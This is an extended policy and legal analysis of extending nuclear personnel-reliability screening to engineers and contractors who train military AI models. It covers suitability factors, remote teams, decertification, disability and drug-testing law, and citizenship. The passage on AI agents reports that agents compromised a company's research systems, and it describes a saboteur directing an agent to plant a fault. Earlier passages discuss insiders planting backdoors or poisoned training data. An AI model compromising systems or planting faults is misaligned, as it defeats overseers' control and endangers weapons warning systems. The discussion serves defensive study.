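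The NRC has since been moving toward later screening. Section 73.56 requires the full access program before nuclear fuel arrives on site, with simpler measures before then. In June, the NRC (2026) proposed delaying the full program until workers load fuel into the reactor, as it had already allowed at two new units of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. It reasons that fresh fuel becomes more dangerous only when loading begins. That makes sense for the risk from the fuel, but it doesn't address faults that someone may already have built into the plant. A rule that certified AI developers only once their model entered service would have the same weakness.

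### A lighter program for newer reactors

In March 2026 the NRC finished a separate set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. Some of these plants can use a simpler access program, section 73.120, if they meet criteria for lighter security. *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* (eCFR) keeps the clause about electronic means, on site or remote, word for word. Plants must still make sure that the people it covers are trustworthy and subject to behavioral observation, which can be done by video.

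Many of the other requirements do not apply. There is no psychological assessment, and plants need to update criminal-record checks only every ten years. The rules for the detailed background investigation are written for people who seek unescorted access, so it is unclear how much of the investigation applies to someone who works only remotely.

In June the NRC proposed opening this lighter program to other reactors that can show an attacker could not cause serious damage even if no guards or operators stepped in. It also proposed dropping the repeated credit checks at all plants, because in its experience they "add little value" compared with criminal-record updates and observation by colleagues. Plants could also replace some periodic checks with an FBI service that automatically reports new arrests.

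The NRC expects the whole package, which also covers drug testing, spent fuel and guard training, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. It has evidently not finished the rule, since *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule at the end of October as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order behind both.

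The NRC has therefore kept the principle that remote computer staff belong in the program but reduced the requirements they must meet. An official designing coverage for AI developers could likewise decide whom to cover separately from what to require of them.

### Scientists who work with dangerous pathogens

Civilian biologists resemble AI developers more than reactor staff do, because many work at universities and few think of themselves as part of a weapons program. The government restricts work with "select agents," which are listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax and plague. By 2008, anyone who wanted access had to pass an FBI check for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction.

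That August, the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory in Maryland, as the person who had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had died by suicide a few days earlier, so no court tried the case. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, how to ensure that people with access to select agents were reliable. An obvious option was a national program modeled on the ones for nuclear weapons.

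In its May 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended against a national reliability program for people who work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. The board found too little evidence that reliability programs reduce the insider threat to justify the burden on laboratories. It also worried that a heavy program would drive scientists away from research that the country needed for its defense. It preferred to build on the existing checks and encourage a culture in which scientists take responsibility for security and raise concerns about colleagues. It suggested shortening the list of agents or dividing it by risk, so that the strictest rules would apply only to the most dangerous ones.

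The board argued that evidence was missing, but missing evidence doesn't show that a program fails. Insider attacks are so rare that even a good program might have no measurable record of success. The Ivins case also gives some support to screening. Experts who later reviewed his psychiatric records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. They had the benefit of hindsight and accepted the FBI's conclusion, but his records at least contained relevant information for a medical review to find.

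The government ended up between the two positions. In July 2010, President Obama signed Executive Order 13546, which required agencies to identify the agents that posed the greatest risk. Rules issued in 2012 put those agents, including the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, in a category called Tier 1. An institution that holds a Tier 1 agent must assess people's suitability before giving them access and continue to assess them afterward. It must also have procedures for staff to report their own problems and concerns about colleagues. But each institution writes its own procedures, and the regulations don't prescribe a psychological test or create anything like a PRP certifying official.

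### What carries over to AI developers

The reactor rule is the best template for the wording because it covers people based on what they can do to a system, regardless of their location or job title. A similar clause could cover anyone whose duties let them change the behavior of a designated nuclear model. It would clearly include an engineer who updates a model in service. It would probably miss the curators who worked on an early prototype, unless officials accepted Branch and Baker's argument about delayed effects and extended the clause to cover development.

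Any clause extending reliability coverage to AI engineers needs a list of the systems it protects. Reactor operators have to identify their critical digital systems, and the government publishes the list of select agents. Nobody has published an equivalent list of AI models in the nuclear enterprise, and without one a company couldn't tell which of its engineers needed certification. Making the list might be more useful than the certification, because checkers could also use it to decide which models to examine.

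The government has less power over AI companies than over reactors or pathogen laboratories. Running a reactor requires a license and keeping the anthrax bacterium requires registration, but an AI company can turn down nuclear work and sell to other customers. Its engineers can also change jobs without leaving their field. The biosecurity board's fear of driving people away should carry more weight for AI, though it is unclear how many engineers would refuse.

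Bacteria reproduce, so a scientist can take too few cells for an inventory to show the loss and grow more elsewhere. Laboratories therefore depend heavily on the character of the people inside. A model trainer, by contrast, leaves files that the employer can check again. DOE requires managers to look for other controls before nominating someone, and a manager would find many more of them for a model trainer than for an anthrax researcher.

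## Continuing evaluation: what screening would catch in an AI development team

If a manager tried those other controls and still wanted a model trainer in the PRP, the certifying official would judge the trainer against the same nine suitability factors as a missile crew member. The Department of Defense lists these as personal conduct; emotional, mental and personality disorders; finances; criminal conduct; drug misuse; alcohol; sexual harassment and assault; security violations; and misuse of information technology. Each factor has some conditions that count against a person and others that reduce the concern. For example, debt matters less if it came from a layoff or a medical emergency.

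Misuse of information technology is the factor closest to an AI engineer's work. It covers unauthorized changes to information on a computer system and bringing in software or media without permission. But a curator who slips poisoned examples into a dataset has permission to add examples, and might not break any access rule unless the project has written down which changes it authorizes. The Pentagon can't easily tell how often officials use this factor, because the recommended form for the services' annual PRP reports has entries for removals under the other eight factors and for medical conditions, but not for misuse of information technology.

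In six situations the official must reject or remove the person:

- failing a prescribed alcohol treatment program, or not taking part in it
- growing, making or dealing illegal drugs
- a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder
- having ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks
- losing a security clearance
- losing the certifying official's confidence

Four of the six concern drugs or alcohol, and none mentions tampering with software. The flashback rule would presumably exclude an engineer who took LSD once at university, though that has almost no bearing on how they train models fifteen years later. The department allows reinstatement only when the reason for removal no longer exists, so on a literal reading the engineer could never return.

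Loss of confidence would be the most important ground for decertification in an AI team, because it lets the official act on suspicion without proof. It only works if the official knows enough about training models to recognize what should raise suspicion.

### Five ways a component can go wrong

The table rates how much each factor would help against these problems: a developer sabotaging a model, a foreign service recruiting or coercing a developer, an intruder using a developer's stolen account, a developer carelessly skipping a procedure, and a developer making an honest mistake while following every procedure. The ratings are judgments based on the wording of the factors, not measured results.

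| Suitability factor | Sabotage | Recruitment or coercion | Stolen account | Carelessness | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal conduct | Some | Some | Little | Some | None |
| Emotional, mental and personality disorders | Some | Little | None | Some | Little |
| Finances | Little | Good | None | None | None |
| Criminal conduct | Little | Some | None | Little | None |
| Drug misuse | Little | Some | Little | Some | Some |
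| Alcohol | Little | Some | Little | Some | Some |
| Sexual harassment and assault | Little | Little | None | None | None |
| Security violations | Some | Little | Some | Good | None |
| Misuse of information technology | Some | Little | Some | Good | None |

Screening can help against sabotage mainly by finding the motive, because planting a backdoor looks to colleagues like ordinary engineering work, whereas they can see that a technician near a weapon is drunk. They are most likely to notice a grievance, which ByteDance alleged was its intern's motive. Lying and aggressive behavior are also visible, and an earlier break-in to a computer system might have been practice for sabotage. An ideological saboteur can hide all of these signs. The official also has to notice the problem in time, since an engineer training a model may need only one afternoon to plant a fault.

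The factors are better suited to detecting recruitment. Someone deep in debt is an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service, and unexplained wealth may mean the service has already paid them. Crimes, addictions and secrets can expose a person to blackmail. The certifying official also hears from people who have better sources than the engineer's colleagues do. The Department of the Air Force requires its criminal investigators to tell the official about any suitability factor they find, and unit staff share relevant information with the insider threat program.

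Coercion can happen without any of these signs. If a foreign government threatened an engineer's parents, the engineer's bank account and criminal record would look the same as before, and the official would probably learn of the threat only if the engineer reported it. The Air Force tells its officials that removal from the program is not a punishment, which should make reporting easier. But a contractor hired only for PRP work might still lose the job if removed.

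Reliability screening hardly helps against a stolen account, because an intruder can also misuse the account of a sober, solvent and trusted engineer. An account is somewhat easier to steal if its owner has shared passwords or installed unapproved software. Login keys that an intruder can't copy would protect the account regardless of the engineer's habits.

The factors on security and computer use work fairly well against carelessness. The department counts deliberate, repeated or negligent violations, which would cover an engineer who keeps downloading unvetted datasets. But a training system that blocks unvetted data would stop all engineers from using it, without anyone having to judge their character.

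The program can do almost nothing about honest errors. The department is more lenient when a violation is inadvertent or results from poor training. Suspending an engineer who is drinking heavily or taking a sedating medicine could prevent a few mistakes, which accounts for the ratings in the last column. But a rested, sober labeler can still confuse two kinds of missile track, and the remedy for that is a second labeler. The Air Force also warns against using the PRP as a "quality control tool" for removing people solely for assignment reasons or to avoid risk.

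Honest errors and carelessness are probably much more common than treason in any software team. Screening would therefore miss most of the faults in a model, though it might prevent some of the worst.

### A positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty

To qualify for the PRP, a person must have a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty," a phrase the department doesn't define. A related condition, "poor attitude or lack of motivation," oddly appears among the warning signs for emotional and mental disorders.

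The requirement is reasonable because someone who thinks nuclear weapons are immoral has a motive to disable one, which is one of the harms the program exists to prevent. The motive matters more when the act is hard to detect. If nobody can reliably find a backdoor in a finished model, it makes sense to ask whether the person training it wants the system to work. An interview can also reveal resentment that a credit check would miss.

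The required attitude is easy to fake, however. A spy or a sensible saboteur would show an excellent one. The requirement mostly screens out people who are honest about their doubts and people who never apply because they expect to fail.

Some of those people are useful, because a developer who distrusts a model is more likely to look for cases where it fails and to object when a program office wants to field it anyway. A certifying official under schedule pressure could sincerely mistake that objection for a poor attitude. The engineer would have few protections. The senior official who reviews a decertification may choose whether to hear the engineer's side, and in the Air Force a later request for reconsideration goes up through the same chain of command.

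The duty to report problems doesn't fully solve this, because it concerns the behavior and circumstances of people in the program. It doesn't clearly cover faults in a product, such as an engineer's discovery that a model misses a certain kind of launch.

The attitude requirement as written probably does more harm than good for people who test models. The balance is closer for trainers, who can do more damage in secret. For both groups, it would help to read the requirement as being about attitude toward the *duty*, so that an engineer who works carefully, follows the rules and thinks the model isn't ready should pass. A service could tell its certifying officials that reporting a fault never counts as a poor attitude, which would interpret the existing standard without adding a new one.

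### Teams the certifying official rarely sees

Continuing evaluation depends on someone noticing that a person has changed. The official must observe certified people "on a frequent and consistent basis," and these observations, combined with those of colleagues, must be detailed enough for a thorough evaluation. Four engineers in one cleared office, with a government program manager down the hall, could meet that standard, because they would notice if one of them stopped sleeping or began to talk bitterly about the project.

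A company that trains models is often organized differently. The curators may work for a subcontractor in another state, the trainers may log in from several cities, and a specialist may join for three months. The contract names the certifying official, who could be an officer responsible for evaluating a team they had never met.

For people outside routine observation, the department uses individual plans of extra interviews and record checks. The person must also agree to let officials review information about their life on and off duty, such as police and credit records. In the Air Force, the headquarters office of the deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence and nuclear integration approves these plans. This arrangement can work for a few unusual cases, but it would be slow for sixty engineers at five subcontractors.

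The Air Force's rules on absence roughly indicate how long it will tolerate a gap in observation. If a certified person spends more than 60 days on deployment, temporary duty or leave, and continuing evaluation is not possible, staff must screen the records from that period and the official must interview the person before they resume PRP duties. A reservist who goes more than 75 days without nuclear duty or training faces the same check. A remote engineer could easily go 60 days without meeting the official and, unlike the absent airman, would keep changing the model throughout.

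Short contracts create another difficulty, because an official can't notice a change in someone without knowing what is normal for them. When the Air Force moves active-duty members into PRP jobs, it screens them beforehand, and the old base monitors them until they arrive at the new one. It has no such handover for contractors. The official could call a contractor's previous supervisor, which the department already suggests to fill gaps in observation. The official might learn more from that call than from several interviews with the contractor.

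Security agencies that receive adverse information about a contractor forward it to the certifying official. The company may appoint its own PRP monitor to handle daily administration, but the Air Force allows certifying officials to delegate their authority only to a deputy or equivalent, and not routinely. The company's team leader, who talks to the engineers every day, can report a concern but can't suspend anyone.

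These problems would shrink if the Air Force applied its existing rule that contractors may perform nuclear duties only in authorized facilities. Covered engineers could no longer train the model from home, so colleagues would see them regularly. The company would need more office space and would lose some recruits.

A software team also produces evidence about its members that a maintenance crew doesn't, such as logs of who opened which dataset and when, and who reran a job without explanation. The department's suggested tools for people outside routine observation don't include work logs, but the list only gives examples, so a plan could add them. For someone who trains models remotely, a weekly log review by someone who understands the logs would probably reveal more than an annual credit check. It would still miss a trainer who planted a fault during an approved run.

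### Models that stay in service after their trainer leaves

When a certifying official removes a maintenance technician from the PRP, most of the danger ends because the technician can no longer touch a weapon. A bad part could remain in place, but under the two-person concept, a second certified person who could spot a wrong act watched the work. Removing a model trainer only prevents that person from making future changes. The model they built last year continues to run, possibly at several sites, and perhaps nobody who could recognize a planted fault watched the training.

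Neither the Defense Department's steps for suspension and decertification nor the Air Force's version requires anyone to check what a decertified person has already done. The department's steps are to notify people, review the decision and record it. The Air Force adds a form, updates to personnel databases, and a notice to the local security office, which decides whether to tell the insider threat program. That notice could lead to an investigation of the person's work. A commander can always order a check, and a classified directive might require one. The published rules were designed for jobs where removing the person removes most of the risk.

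A rule for AI work would have to depend on why the engineer was removed. If an engineer loses certification for dishonesty, tampering with a computer system or unexplained wealth, somebody should re-examine every dataset and model the engineer could have altered. If the reason is a new prescription, checking years of work would be a waste, though colleagues might review the past few weeks for mistakes. Suspensions are harder because they can last up to a year, which is a long time to leave a questionable model in a warning system while officials decide.

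The starting date is also hard to pick, because officials know when they lost confidence in someone but rarely when that person became untrustworthy. The safest course for a small classifier is to retrain it from audited data without the engineer's contributions. Retraining a large model might cost too much, and the unit would need another model to use in the meantime. A program could keep an earlier version that other people had trained for this purpose.

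A burdensome recheck would also give officials a reason not to decertify anyone. An official who knew that removing an engineer would take a warning model out of service might give that engineer another chance. Random rechecks of everyone's work would weaken this incentive, because some models would be re-examined anyway. Random rechecks would also cover the work of people who had left in good standing. Their certification ends when they move to other work, and the official stops observing them, but they still know where the model fails.

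### AI agents that write the code and run the training

The suitability factors are designed for work done by people, but by late 2026 people do only part of the work at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's research staff use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing code and running experiments. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Monitoring training and other runs was among the fastest-growing uses. People still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

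OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18 and subtitled *The jagged frontier*, examines where the agents remain weak. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. But OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development," according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

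These figures come from one company with unusually good access to its own agents. A contractor on a classified network probably has weaker agents. But agents may already help write some of a military model's training code, and they could soon write much of it.

Nobody can certify an AI agent under the PRP, because it has no debts, medical history or allegiance, and the department's definitions refer to individuals. The duty would have to fall on people, and the existing definition of access can be used to identify them. An engineer who can tell an agent to change a critical component has the opportunity to modify it, just like one who makes the change directly. So does the administrator who controls the agent's standing instructions and permissions, because a hidden instruction could affect every job the agent does.

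The person who approves the agent's work also has access if that approval is enough to put a change into service. The approver is supposed to serve as a check on everyone else, which takes time to read. At OpenAI's ratio, one person's workday corresponds to nearly 25 hours of agent time. If reviewing the output took a quarter as long as producing it, the reviewer would spend more than six hours of an eight-hour day reading. Many reviewers would use another agent to help, but no rule allows an AI monitor to substitute for the certified observer.

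AI agents may make the PRP easier to apply in one way. If four people with agents can replace a team of twenty, the government has fewer people to certify, in line with the rule that keeps positions to a minimum, and the certifying official can know all four well. Each of them also has more influence over the model than any member of the old team had, which strengthens the case for certifying them.

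Certifying engineers would do nothing to stop an agent that misbehaves on its own. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. Credit checks and interviews with engineers would not have predicted that. Narrow permissions and tamper-proof logs are the obvious defenses against both misbehaving agents and intruders with stolen accounts.

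Certifying officials would also need to decide when to hold an engineer responsible for what an agent did. Suppose an agent altered a locked dataset while trying to finish a task. The department treats unintentional misuse of a computer system as a mitigating condition, so the engineer should usually keep their certification, unless they gave the agent far more freedom than the task needed. A saboteur could exploit this leniency by telling an agent to plant a fault and then blaming the agent. The program would therefore have to store every instruction the engineer gave the agent where neither of them could edit it.

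## Consent, privacy and citizenship: legal limits on covering contractor staff

Most of the people who could alter a military model work for companies, and a commander cannot order a company's engineer to hand over medical records. The government needs a contract and the engineer's signed consent, and it must comply with the Constitution and with disability, immigration and state employment law.

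### How a contract reaches an engineer

The Department of Defense requires its services and agencies to write the PRP's standards into contracts for nuclear work. In the Air Force, the office that needs the work drafts the job description with a contracting officer and the base's security staff, and the contract must include those standards.

Suppose the Air Force classes a model as a critical component, hires a company to retrain it, and designates the two engineers who run the training as holding critical positions. The contract names a government official to certify them. Each engineer must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance and authorize release of their health records. The Department of the Air Force also requires a drug test within 30 duty days before or after the first certification. It tests service members in the program every calendar year, but later tests for the engineers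 depend on the contract.

If a contractor's engineer loses certification, the contracting officer tells the company, which must take the engineer off the nuclear work. The government doesn't fire the engineer, but a company with a single nuclear contract may have no other work for them.

The certifying official can require engineers to sign releases, or the company to remove someone the official distrusts, only if the contract says so. If the government wants to add these terms later, the company can ask for more money or decline.

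### The preference for government staff

A 2012 Department of Defense instruction allowed only military and civilian personnel to fill PRP positions, unless the head of the service or agency decided that the job required contractors and that their services were essential. The department kept this rule when it reissued the instruction in 2016, and the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed that instruction this summer.

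The 2012 version also confined contract employees to specified bases and cleared company facilities. The 2016 version dropped that sentence, but the Air Force has kept a similar limit in its own rules.

The preference is a modest obstacle for AI work. The services have few people who can train a modern model, so a service secretary could honestly find that contractors are essential. But the secretary still has to make that decision, which is a good time to ask whether the whole job needs a contractor. A company could write the training code while a government engineer runs the final training, which would leave fewer contractor positions to certify.

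### Medical questions and disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act (42 U.S.C. 12112(d)) bars employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer. After the offer, an employer may require a medical examination if everyone entering that kind of job takes one. Once someone is working, the employer may require medical examinations or ask about disabilities only if the examinations or questions are "job-related and consistent with business necessity." The employer must keep the results in separate, confidential files.

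A PRP review of an engineer already on the payroll falls under the strictest of these rules, if the ADA applies to it at all. The act doesn't count the federal government as an employer, and the engineer doesn't work for the government anyway. The company is the employer, but it may never see the records. A clinician reads them and tells a government official what bears on reliability. (The clinician can be on a contractor's staff, which would bring the company much closer to the questions.)

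The company can't defend itself just by pointing to the contract, because the ADA also forbids an employer to take part in a contract that subjects its own staff to discrimination. A regulation of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the act, offers a better defense by letting an employer argue that another federal law or regulation required what it did. That defense works well for the HRP, because the Energy Department published the program as a regulation. It is harder to make for the PRP, because the Defense Department's medical rules are in an internal manual that binds a company only through its contract, though a court would probably still side with the company over a cleared nuclear position.

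Section 501 of the Rehabilitation Act applies the ADA's employment standards to federal civilian employees. Courts have generally held that neither law protects uniformed service members, so the PRP's medical rules were developed largely for people who couldn't bring a disability claim. Extending the rules to a software company would expose them to legal challenges that missile crews can't bring.

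*Conroy v. New York State Department of Correctional Services* (2003) suggests how a court might judge business necessity for a model trainer. The case concerned a rule that prison staff had to disclose a general diagnosis when they returned from certain sick leave. A federal appeals court held that the employer must show that such a question serves a vital need and is no more intrusive than necessary. Similarly, under EEOC guidance from 2000, an airline may require pilots to report medication that could affect their flying, but a fire department may not require its office staff to do so.

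A model trainer falls somewhere between the pilot and the office worker. A trainer on a sedating drug might choose the wrong settings, but colleagues would have weeks to find the mistake before anyone installed the model. Impairment is therefore a weak reason to read a trainer's medical records. The government could argue instead that it is worried about deliberate harm. That is more serious, but medical records are poor evidence of that risk, and a court applying *Conroy* might ask why the government needs all of them.

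Alcohol raises the same difficulty. The Defense Department suspends anyone with a diagnosed alcohol use disorder, even a mild one, from PRP duties. They can return only after they have completed treatment, become more reliable at work and received a favorable medical prognosis. The ADA lets an employer hold a person with alcoholism to the same standards as everyone else, but it can protect someone with the diagnosis who does the job well.

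The PRP could copy a safeguard from the HRP. According to the eCFR, an HRP assessment can't go ahead until the employer has given the program's doctor and psychologist an analysis of the tasks in the job. The PRP manual has no matching step. An analysis of an AI trainer's job would show the doctor which conditions matter for that work and help the government defend the questions it asks.

Under federal health privacy rules, an engineer can revoke an authorization to release health records in writing at any time. However, the PRP requires certified people to agree to have their records reviewed, so an engineer who revoked the authorization would almost certainly be removed from PRP duty. Consent is voluntary in the sense that nobody has to hold a PRP job, but that is less reassuring to someone whose job became a PRP position halfway through a project.

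### Drug tests in court

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that required railroads to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed tests after some safety violations. Although the railroads were private, the government was involved enough in the testing that the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches applied. The Court allowed the tests without a warrant or suspicion of a particular worker because even a brief lapse by a train crew can kill people. A contractor that tests engineers because the Pentagon requires it would very likely face the same constitutional standard.

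*National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* concerned drug tests for customs employees who sought certain promotions or transfers. The Supreme Court upheld the tests for those who would intercept drugs or carry guns. It also accepted that the government may test people to protect classified material, but it sent that part of the case back because the Customs Service had included jobs such as baggage clerk and messenger, and the Court couldn't tell whether they really involved sensitive information.

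Later courts have been fairly generous to the government where clearances or reactors are involved. In *Harmon v. Thornburgh* (1989), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed random drug tests of Justice Department staff with Top Secret clearances, but it did not let the department test prosecutors merely because they handled criminal cases. In 1992 another appeals court upheld random tests of clerical and warehouse workers who could enter the protected area of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California without an escort.

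*Harmon* is the better precedent for drug testing model trainers. *Skinner* depends on the danger of a momentary lapse, and a trainer's momentary lapse is rarely dangerous. The *Harmon* court accepted testing for government lawyers with Top Secret clearance, and it would probably also accept testing for trainers in critical PRP positions, who need Top Secret eligibility. The case would be weaker for a labeler with no clearance who sorts unclassified recordings.

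### Contract terms and state cannabis laws

The usual drug-testing terms come from *Drug-Free Work Force* (2024), a standard contract clause in the Pentagon's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The clause requires a company to have a testing program for employees in "sensitive positions," which means everyone with access to classified information and anyone else the company considers to be in a position of high trust. The company decides how many people to test and on what criteria.

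Companies can differ in which employees they test. Georgia Tech's *Research Procedure for Drug Testing to Demonstrate Compliance with DFARS 252.226-7003* covers employees with a clearance who work on a project that requires it, along with some staff on other federal awards. A company that tested two of its hundred cleared engineers in a year might comply with the clause, but no commander would accept that rate for a missile crew. If officials want more testing, they have to write it into the contract.

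The clause's testing provisions also don't apply where they are inconsistent with state or local law or an existing union agreement. That could matter in California, where many AI engineers live. Since 2024 the state has barred most employers from penalizing workers for off-duty cannabis use, or for a test that finds only the inactive traces that cannabis leaves in the body for weeks. New York also protects legal off-duty use.

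Both states made exceptions that narrow the conflict. California exempts positions that require a federal background investigation or clearance. New York lets an employer act if it would otherwise violate a federal mandate or lose a federal contract. An engineer in a PRP position would fall under the California exception and probably the New York one. An uncleared curator in San Francisco would keep California's protection, because the exception wouldn't apply and the DFARS clause doesn't override state law.

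The DFARS clause defines illegal drugs as those in Schedules I and II, the strictest federal categories. The government has been moving toward placing cannabis in Schedule III, and any cannabis product that moved there would fall outside the clause's definition. The PRP would still cover it, because it defines misuse as taking any substance mainly to alter one's mental state, outside its prescribed medical purpose.

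The PRP treats growing cannabis much more harshly than using it. Cannabis use before military service doesn't necessarily disqualify a candidate, but unauthorized cultivation does, and the department specifically includes cannabis products in that rule. Read literally, the rule could permanently bar an engineer who once grew a few plants at home, legally under California law, because federal law doesn't recognize the state's permission.

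### Background questions for contract scientists

*NASA v. Nelson* (2011) is the Supreme Court case closest to the situation of an AI contractor. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory belongs to NASA, but its staff work for the California Institute of Technology. Twenty-eight of them, all in jobs that NASA rated low risk, objected when the government began requiring background checks for long-serving contract employees. One form asked employees about recent drug use and any treatment for it. Another asked their references about the employee's financial integrity and mental or emotional stability, among other things.

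The Court rejected the challenge without dissent. It assumed for the sake of argument that the Constitution protects some privacy of personal information, and found the questions reasonable even so. It also refused to treat contract staff differently from civil servants, since the two groups did much the same work. The government didn't have to prove that each question was necessary, and the Privacy Act limited what it could do with the answers.

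If the government can ask scientists in low-risk jobs these questions, it can surely ask them of someone who trains a nuclear model. The decision doesn't settle the rest of the PRP, because a question about drug treatment is much narrower than a review of someone's whole medical and mental health record, and the laboratory's staff weren't facing continuous observation off duty.

The justices also relied on the government's role as manager of its own operations, where it has more latitude than when it regulates private citizens. Those operations include the work of an engineer at a defense contractor, but not that of a researcher at a company that only sells software to the public.

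### What judges will review

Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a Navy facility in Washington State that refitted Trident submarines, which carry nuclear missiles. The Navy refused him a clearance because of criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, then removed him because the job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it was right to refuse the clearance. The Court reasoned that the responsible agencies should judge whether someone will compromise secrets, and that nobody has a right to a clearance.

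*Egan* concerned security clearances, and the Supreme Court has never applied it to the PRP. Lower courts have extended it to decisions closer to PRP certification. In *Beattie v. Boeing* (1994), an appeals court refused to review a decision to deny a Boeing employee unescorted access to the Air Force One program. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), another applied *Egan* to Defense Department jobs that were sensitive but didn't involve classified information. A certifying official who loses confidence in an engineer is making the kind of prediction those judges declined to second-guess.

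Most engineers who sued over a decertification would probably lose without a ruling on whether the official was right. They could fairly argue for more review because the PRP also involves medical conclusions and factual findings, which judges review all the time. A judge could decide whether an engineer failed a drug test without predicting the engineer's behavior. Courts can also hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly barred them, as the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a CIA employee dismissed because of his homosexuality.

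### Citizenship

In 2012 the Defense Department limited PRP positions to US citizens and US nationals. (Nationals who aren't citizens are mostly people born in American Samoa.) The 2016 instruction requires a person to "be a U.S. citizen" and doesn't mention nationals. The clearance rules have much the same effect, because every PRP position requires eligibility for an ordinary clearance and non-citizens aren't eligible, though they can sometimes get limited access to particular classified information.

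This rule would exclude many of the best AI researchers in the country. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those in roughly the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Students on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science, according to the National Science Foundation.

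These numbers overstate the problem for the PRP. MacroPolo counted where people studied, not their nationality, and many of them have since become citizens. Companies with classified contracts already staff them with citizens. The rule would cause the most difficulty when the military adopts a model that a commercial team has already built, because some of the people who understand the model best couldn't be certified to update it.

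Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, a company generally may not turn applicants away for not being citizens if they are refugees, people granted asylum, or permanent residents who haven't missed the statute's deadline to apply for citizenship. The statute makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. It doesn't protect people on temporary work visas from citizenship discrimination.

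A contract that includes the PRP's standards therefore permits a citizens-only rule for the PRP positions, but not for the rest of the company's AI staff, even if a single rule would be simpler. Honda Aircraft paid a civil penalty in 2019 after the Justice Department concluded that it had wrongly limited jobs to citizens, and in some cases permanent residents, because it misunderstood the arms-export rules. Those rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum much like citizens, but the PRP does not.

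Non-citizens can still contribute if they have no access to the critical component. A permanent resident could write a general data-cleaning tool, which certified engineers would review before using it on the nuclear project. The exemption for people under observation might also help, but only if a certified colleague could recognize a bad change, and reviewers of machine-learning work often can't.

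### An engineer who loses certification

An engineer who thinks an official has made a mistake has far better remedies at a weapons laboratory than at an Air Force contractor.

| | PRP, Air Force contractor | HRP |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Written reasons within 15 working days of the official's decision | Written notice within 5 business days of temporary removal |
| Pay while officials decide | Up to the company | Temporary removal is not in itself grounds for losing pay or benefits |
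| Who makes the decision | Certifying official, with a more senior official's approval | The site's senior federal manager |
| Hearing | No right to one | Before an administrative judge, if requested within 20 working days |
| Witnesses | No right to question them | The engineer can call and cross-examine them, within security limits |
| Lawyer | No provision | Allowed, at the engineer's expense |
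| Further review | Written request through the chain of command to Air Force headquarters | Either side can appeal to an under secretary |

The table describes the HRP as of July 10, 2026. An HRP hearing is hard to win because the engineer must show that the manager's decision was clearly erroneous or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. The judge may not consider evidence that the engineer has reformed since the decision, and must resolve any doubt against the engineer. An engineer who lost certification for refusing to cooperate can ask the manager to reconsider but can't have a hearing.

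Even so, the hearing gives the engineer a chance to expose a plain mistake. Suppose an official removed a trainer because logs showed that a locked dataset had been altered from the trainer's account. At an HRP hearing, the trainer could call the network administrator as a witness and show that an intruder had used the account. A trainer in the PRP could write a letter, and the reviewing official could choose whether to ask questions.

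Oddly, the same PRP contractor would have better protection against losing a clearance. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer at a company that worked for the Navy, lost his clearance and then his job in 1953, partly because of statements by people he never got to question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither the president nor Congress had authorized the Defense Department to take someone's livelihood that way. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which gave contractor employees a hearing before they lost access to classified information. The Energy Department still cites that order among the legal bases for the HRP, although the order doesn't mention reliability programs.

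Whether the Constitution requires more for the PRP depends on how much the engineer loses. In 1961 the Court considered the case of Rachel Brawner, a cook for a private company at a Navy weapons plant in Washington. The Navy had taken away her badge on security grounds without a hearing, and the Court upheld the decision five to four, in part because she could still work as a cook anywhere else. An AI engineer who loses a PRP job can also find work elsewhere, so a court would probably side with the government. The engineer's best counterargument is that the decertification goes on a permanent record, which other defense employers might hold against them.

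The services could fix this without waiting for a court. The Defense Department forbids them to add PRP requirements but lets them write their own procedures. It also requires them to ensure "due process" but doesn't define the term. The Air Force could therefore offer contractors an HRP-style hearing under the current manual. A hearing would slow some removals, but the official could suspend the engineer from PRP duties in the meantime, so the model would be no less safe.

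### Staff at a commercial supplier

All of this concerns people whom a contract can bind. A defense contractor can accept PRP terms for its own engineers and pass them on to a subcontractor that retrains the military version of a model.

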